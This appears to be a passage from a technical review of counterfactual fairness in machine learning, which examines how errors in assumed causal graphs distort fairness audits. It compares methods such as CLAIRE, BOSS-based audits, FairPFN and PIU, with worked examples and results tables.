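Jing Ma, Ruocheng Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data*, give an example about predicting salaries. Race A is 0 or 1, with half of the people in each group. It affects education X₁, which affects salary Y, which in turn affects the kind of car a person buys, X₂:

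X₁ = A + U + noise

Y = X₁ + noise

X₂ = Y + noise

U is an unrecorded variable, such as location, and each noise term has variance 1. A linear predictor of salary is w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + w_A·A. Changing A from 0 to 1 raises both X₁ and X₂ by 1, so it changes the prediction by w₁ + w₂ + w_A. Counterfactual fairness, which counts all causal paths, requires this sum to be zero.

Suppose the analyst believes that the car affects the salary. In that graph race does not affect the car, so the fairness penalty becomes |w₁ + w_A| and places no limit on w₂. Jing Ma and colleagues stop at these formulas, but it is easy to work out the most accurate predictor under each constraint:

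| Predictor | w₁ | w₂ | w_A | Effect of race, wrong graph | Effect of race, true graph | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Fair under the wrong graph | 0.44 | 0.56 | −0.44 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Fair under the true graph | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.75 |

A predictor built with the wrong graph keeps more than half of the effect of race. It is also more accurate than the fair predictor, so an accuracy check would favour it. An auditor using the wrong graph would find the truly fair predictor as unfair as the unconstrained one, but in the opposite direction.

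This particular mistake is easy to detect. The wrong graph implies that race and cars are unrelated, but the average of X₂ differs by 1 between the groups, which a few hundred records would be enough to reveal.

### A missing arrow

If the graph lacks the arrow from race to education, race affects neither feature in the graph, and the penalty reduces to |w_A|. The penalty is then zero for any predictor that gives race no weight. The unconstrained predictor in the table already has w_A = 0, so the penalty would leave its effect at 1.00.

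Jing Ma and colleagues point out that an algorithm may miss such an arrow when one group is small. Suppose 10% of people have A = 1 and U has a variance of 1. With 100 records, the gap in education is about two standard errors, so a significance test would miss it nearly half the time. With 1,000 records, the test would almost never miss it. Small groups are therefore a serious problem mainly when there are few records or the effect is weak.

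A missing arrow can remove an unfair path from the analysis. If the employer in the hiring example leaves out the arrow from gender to number of children, the only unfair path left in the graph is the direct one. The employer then drops gender from the decision rule, leaves every man's recorded number of children unchanged, and reports an unfair effect of zero. But the man who has three children, and would have had two as a woman, still gets his extra point. Estimating the remaining effects more accurately would not correct this, because they do not include the effect of gender through number of children.

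### Learning without a graph

Jing Ma and colleagues propose a method called CLAIRE that needs no graph. It has two stages:

1. An autoencoder compresses each person's features and outcome into a latent variable, then rebuilds them from that variable and A. A penalty keeps the latent variable nearly independent of A, as in PSCF. Switching A in the decoder gives the person's counterfactual features.
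2. A second network learns a summary of the features and predicts the outcome from it. One penalty pulls a person's summary towards that of their counterfactual counterpart. Another discourages summaries whose relationship to the outcome differs between groups.

The last penalty should exclude features like the car, which are effects of the outcome. It relies on the assumption that the outcome depends on its direct causes in the same way in every group. Direct discrimination violates this assumption, because equally educated people of different races then earn different salaries. CLAIRE also assumes that nothing affects A.

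Jing Ma and colleagues compared CLAIRE with two methods that need a causal model, and gave each of those two a true and a wrong graph. One predicts from inferred noise and unaffected features, and the other penalises differences between a person's prediction and their counterpart's. The simulated data have four groups, with 50%, 40%, 5% and 5% of the people. The table measures unfairness by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the predictions must move to turn their distribution under one value of A into their distribution under another. The first two columns of results are for the reversed arrow and the last two for the missing arrow.

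| Method | Prediction error | Unfairness, all groups | Unfairness, two large groups | Unfairness, a large and a small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred noise, true graph | 1.34 | 3.07 | 1.10 | 2.55 |
| Inferred noise, wrong graph | 1.30 | 3.79 | 1.24 | 3.62 |
| Penalty, true graph | 1.32 | 3.32 | 1.13 | 2.84 |
| Penalty, wrong graph | 1.29 | 3.84 | 1.35 | 3.98 |
| CLAIRE, adversarial version | 1.31 | 2.58 | 1.11 | 2.49 |

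As in the salary example, the reversed arrow makes predictions slightly more accurate and less fair. The missing arrow raises unfairness by about 40% when the comparison involves a small group, and by less than 20% when it involves only large groups. This difference fits the simulated equations, in which A affects the small groups much more strongly.

However, both older methods were far from fair even with the true graph. In the test with the reversed arrow, the wrong graph accounted for less than a fifth of their unfairness. Comparing whole distributions can also miss changes that cancel out between individuals.

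On the law school data, CLAIRE's error was 0.910, almost the same as the 0.909 of a predictor that ignores race, yet its measured unfairness was less than a five-hundredth as large. This is surprising if CLAIRE does not use race either. Race affects both earlier grades and test scores, so a predictor that does not use race can remove its effect only by offsetting its effect on one feature against its effect on the other, which should reduce accuracy. The printed formulas are inconsistent about whether race is an input.

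CLAIRE was 78.0% accurate on the Adult data, compared with 74.8% for the better of the two older methods and 74.5% for a constant prediction. In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) later tried a pre-trained version of CLAIRE on the same dataset and saw little improvement over a method designed for fairness between groups. CLAIRE also removes the influence of A along every path, so an employer could not use it to keep the effect of physical strength.

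### Repeating an audit over many graphs

An auditor who doubts the graph can repeat the audit with many graphs and see how much the answer changes. Valério and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Draw 100 samples from the training data, with replacement, and run a graph-learning algorithm called BOSS on each. BOSS returns a class of graphs that fit equally well, because the data often cannot settle which way an arrow points.
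2. List every graph in each class that agrees with the auditor's background knowledge. Measure their disagreement by entropy, which is 0 if all graphs contain the same arrows and 1 if each arrow appears in half of them.
3. Fit structural equations to each graph and compute counterfactual features for every person in the test data.
4. Run the classifier on these features. Report how much each person's score varies between graphs, and the range of the switch rate, which is the share of people with a negative prediction who would get a positive one if A changed.

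Their synthetic data describe 1,000 people with a sensitive attribute A and two features, X₁ and X₂. The classifiers use only the two features. For logistic regression, the results depended heavily on what the auditor assumed:

| Restriction on the graphs | Entropy | Average variance of scores | Switch rate when A goes from 0 to 1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.0126 | 0.21 (0 to 0.60) |
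| A comes before X₁ and X₂ | 0.37 | 0.0006 | 0.58 (0.50 to 0.67) |
| No arrow from A to X₂ | 0.83 | 0.0115 | 0.18 (0 to 0.59) |
| No arrow from A to X₁ | 0.54 | 0.0001 | 0.004 (0 to 0.07) |

The uncertainty comes from the direction of the links. Given the number of graphs in each run, BOSS must have linked A to X₁ and X₁ to X₂ in 91 of the 100 samples without being able to orient either link. When all the possibilities are listed, X₁ is a cause of A in about 64% of the graphs, and in nearly all of those, changing A changes nothing else. The switch rate is therefore about 0 in most graphs and about 0.58 in the rest, which averages to 0.21. If A is gender, graphs in which X₁ causes A are implausible, and requiring A to come first in the causal order removes them.

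The same requirement helped a random forest much less, lowering its variance from 0.0277 to 0.0183. A random forest's score changes in jumps, so small differences between counterfactual features can shift it a lot.

A poorly chosen restriction can raise the uncertainty. Forbidding the arrow from A to X₂, without requiring A to come first, gave the highest entropy. Valério and colleagues suggest that the data do not support a restriction that increases uncertainty. But here the entropy rose above 0.77 only because the average no longer included an arrow that almost every graph had left out.

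Forbidding the arrow from A to X₁ is more dangerous. The simulation includes that arrow, yet forbidding it lowered the entropy and led to a finding, with high confidence, that the classifier was fair.

### COMPAS and Adult

For COMPAS, Valério and colleagues trained classifiers to predict reoffending without using race. In the causal graph, they required race, age and sex to come before the other features and not to affect each other. With gradient boosting, 28.8% of the white defendants predicted not to reoffend would have been predicted to reoffend if they had been African-American, and both ends of the interval were also 28.8%. The rate was 26.5% for logistic regression, with an interval of 24.5% to 29.1%, and about 42% for a random forest.

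On the Adult data, with ten samples instead of 100, the unrestricted audit suggested no discrimination by sex, but with high uncertainty. Requiring sex, age, race and native country to come first in the causal order gave a confident finding of discrimination against women. The entropy rose from 0.50 to 0.67, even though the restriction rules out impossible effects, such as education changing a person's sex. Entropy is therefore a poor guide to whether a restriction is true. It is more useful to test whether background knowledge improves the graph. Cohausz reports in *Causal Graphs and Fairness in Machine Learning* that such knowledge makes learned graphs more accurate, which also helps with assessing fairness.

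The intervals for COMPAS are so narrow partly because Valério and colleagues fitted linear equations and counted all paths together. In a linear model where nothing affects A, the total effect of A on a feature is the difference in that feature's average between otherwise similar groups. Rearranging the arrows among the other features does not change this difference, so graphs that fit the data well must give nearly the same total effect.

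They need not agree about separate paths. Suppose the hiring data fit either of these models, each with normal noise:

- Children affect strength: D = A + U_D and M = A + 0.5D + U_M
- Strength affects children: M = 1.5A + V_M and D = 0.25A + 0.5M + V_D

If U_D and V_M have a variance of 1, and U_M and V_D a variance of 0.75, the two models give identical data. In both, being a man raises D by 1 and M by 1.5, so it raises the score D + M by 2.5. If every path that starts with A → D is unfair and every path that starts with A → M is fair, the unfair effect is 1.5 in the first model, where the extra child also adds half a point of strength, and 0.25 in the second. An audit of the total effect would report a narrow interval around 2.5, but a path-specific audit would have to say that the unfair effect could differ by a factor of six.

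BOSS also assumes that there are no hidden common causes, so it must represent any link between race and prior convictions with arrows between recorded variables. Rho and colleagues used an algorithm that allows for hidden causes and found no causal path from race to the COMPAS score. The two audits examined different scores, but the comparison shows that an audit's result can depend heavily on the choice of graph-learning algorithm.

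### Fairness under several candidate models

An employer who has to make decisions needs more than a range. In 2017, Chris Russell and colleagues proposed training one predictor to be approximately fair under several causal models at once. *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (2018) describes this method as optimisation under a relaxed fairness constraint. It instead proposes combining the candidate models' graphs into one counterfactually fair graph, then using that graph to produce predictions from the individual models. Both approaches require complete structural equations for each candidate model, and both concern the total effect of A.

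In the salary example, exact fairness under both the true graph and the one with the reversed arrow requires w₂ = 0, so the predictor cannot use the car. This raises the mean squared error to 1.25, from 0.75 when the analyst knows the true graph. If race may change the prediction by up to 0.1 under each graph, the error falls to 0.88. But if the analyst adds the graph without an arrow from race to education, only a constant prediction is exactly fair under all three. Including an implausible graph as a precaution can therefore make predictions much less accurate, and it adds no fairness if the true graph is already on the list.

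### Using only unaffected features

Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) avoid structural equations in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*. They start with a class of graphs that fit the data equally well and use only the features that A does not affect in any of them. A relaxed version also uses features that A affects in some of the graphs but not others.

They tested both versions on random linear models. With 30 variables, the averages over 100 models were:

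| Features used | Prediction error | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.597 | 0.155 |
| All except A | 0.601 | 0.143 |
| Relaxed version | 0.797 | 0.020 |
| Unaffected in the true graph | 0.849 | 0 |
| Unaffected in every graph | 1.024 | 0 |

Most of the loss in accuracy comes from dropping affected features, which would be necessary even with the true graph. The rest comes from uncertainty about the graph. Zuo and colleagues derived the class of graphs from the true one, so their test does not include errors in learning the class from data. They also assume no hidden common causes and no selection into the dataset.

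Dropping the features that A affects can reduce accuracy very little if those features matter little to the prediction. In the graph learned from data on 395 students, sex affected only study time, going out and two measures of drinking. Dropping these raised the error in predicting mathematics grades from 3.49 to 3.51. In the salary example, race affects both features, so dropping them leaves nothing to predict from, and the error is 3.25 if U has a variance of 1.

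Zuo and colleagues prove that if nothing affects A, then A affects the same features in every graph in the class. A modeler can then choose features as well as if they knew the true graph. This helps with counterfactual fairness, but the result does not extend to separate paths. In the hiring example with the uncertain arrow, gender affects children and strength in both graphs, but how much of the effect is unfair depends on which graph is correct. Dropping both features would remove the unfair influence, but it would also mean ignoring strength, which the job requires.

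### Averaging a path-specific penalty

In 2023, Chikahara and colleagues extended their PIU penalty to uncertain graphs, and the extension handles separate paths. The user supplies several candidate graphs and marks the unfair paths on each, but does not have to write structural equations. The method computes the PIU penalty for each graph and trains the classifier using the average penalty.

If the true graph is one of n candidates, its penalty is at most n times the average penalty, so PIU is at most 2n times the average. With four candidates and an average penalty of 0.01, PIU is at most 8%, compared with 2% for a single graph known to be correct. A strong guarantee still requires nearly the same decision for everyone in both hypothetical worlds, now under every candidate graph.

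In a simulation, Chikahara and colleagues found that the extension performed about as well as the original method did with the true graph, and better than it did with a wrong one. This is encouraging when the candidate graphs include a good one, but if they all lack the same unfair path, averaging over them cannot account for it.

*The Fairness Hierarchy*, by Zhang, Yao and colleagues, lets the user allow or block individual paths when generating predictions, but it takes a learned graph as given. Chikahara learns a graph over clusters of variables, which is much easier to estimate than one over single variables. This method aims at interventional fairness, which concerns the effect of setting A to a given value and does not require matching each person to a counterfactual counterpart. A reversed arrow inside a cluster no longer matters, but the method cannot treat two paths through the same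 cluster differently.

### Training on simulated causal models

FairPFN, a neural network developed by Robertson and colleagues, works without a causal graph from the user. They trained it once, on about 1.5 million simulated causal models. Each model generated a biased dataset and a second set of outcomes with the arrows out of A removed, and the network learned to predict the second set from the biased data. To apply it to a new problem, the user supplies a dataset and specifies which column is A.

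The causal assumptions are now in the simulator. In every simulated model, A is binary and has no causes, and each variable is a simple function of others plus noise. When Robertson and colleagues tested FairPFN on data in which other variables affected A, it behaved like an ordinary classifier, and a user would get no warning that the correction had failed.

On 600 synthetic datasets that matched the assumptions, the average effect of A on FairPFN's predictions was usually between −0.2 and 0.2. The largest errors came mostly from datasets with fewer than 250 people. When A had a strong effect in the data, FairPFN sometimes overcorrected and favoured the disadvantaged group. In 40% of the datasets, no other method in the comparison was both fairer and more accurate than FairPFN.

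On the law school and Adult data, FairPFN reduced the average effect of race to below 0.01 and was about as accurate as an uncorrected predictor. The effects on individuals were larger. In the law school data, switching a person's race changed their predicted probability by less than 0.05. For Adult, Robertson and colleagues report changes of less than 0.2 in the main text but a maximum of 0.75 in an appendix. They computed these counterfactuals from causal models fitted to assumed graphs, so the results depend on those graphs being right.

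FairPFN removes the total effect of A, and Robertson and colleagues leave removing the effects along individual paths to future work. A network trained on new simulations could learn to remove the effects along only some paths, but the user would still have to say which paths are unfair, and that requires at least a rough graph.
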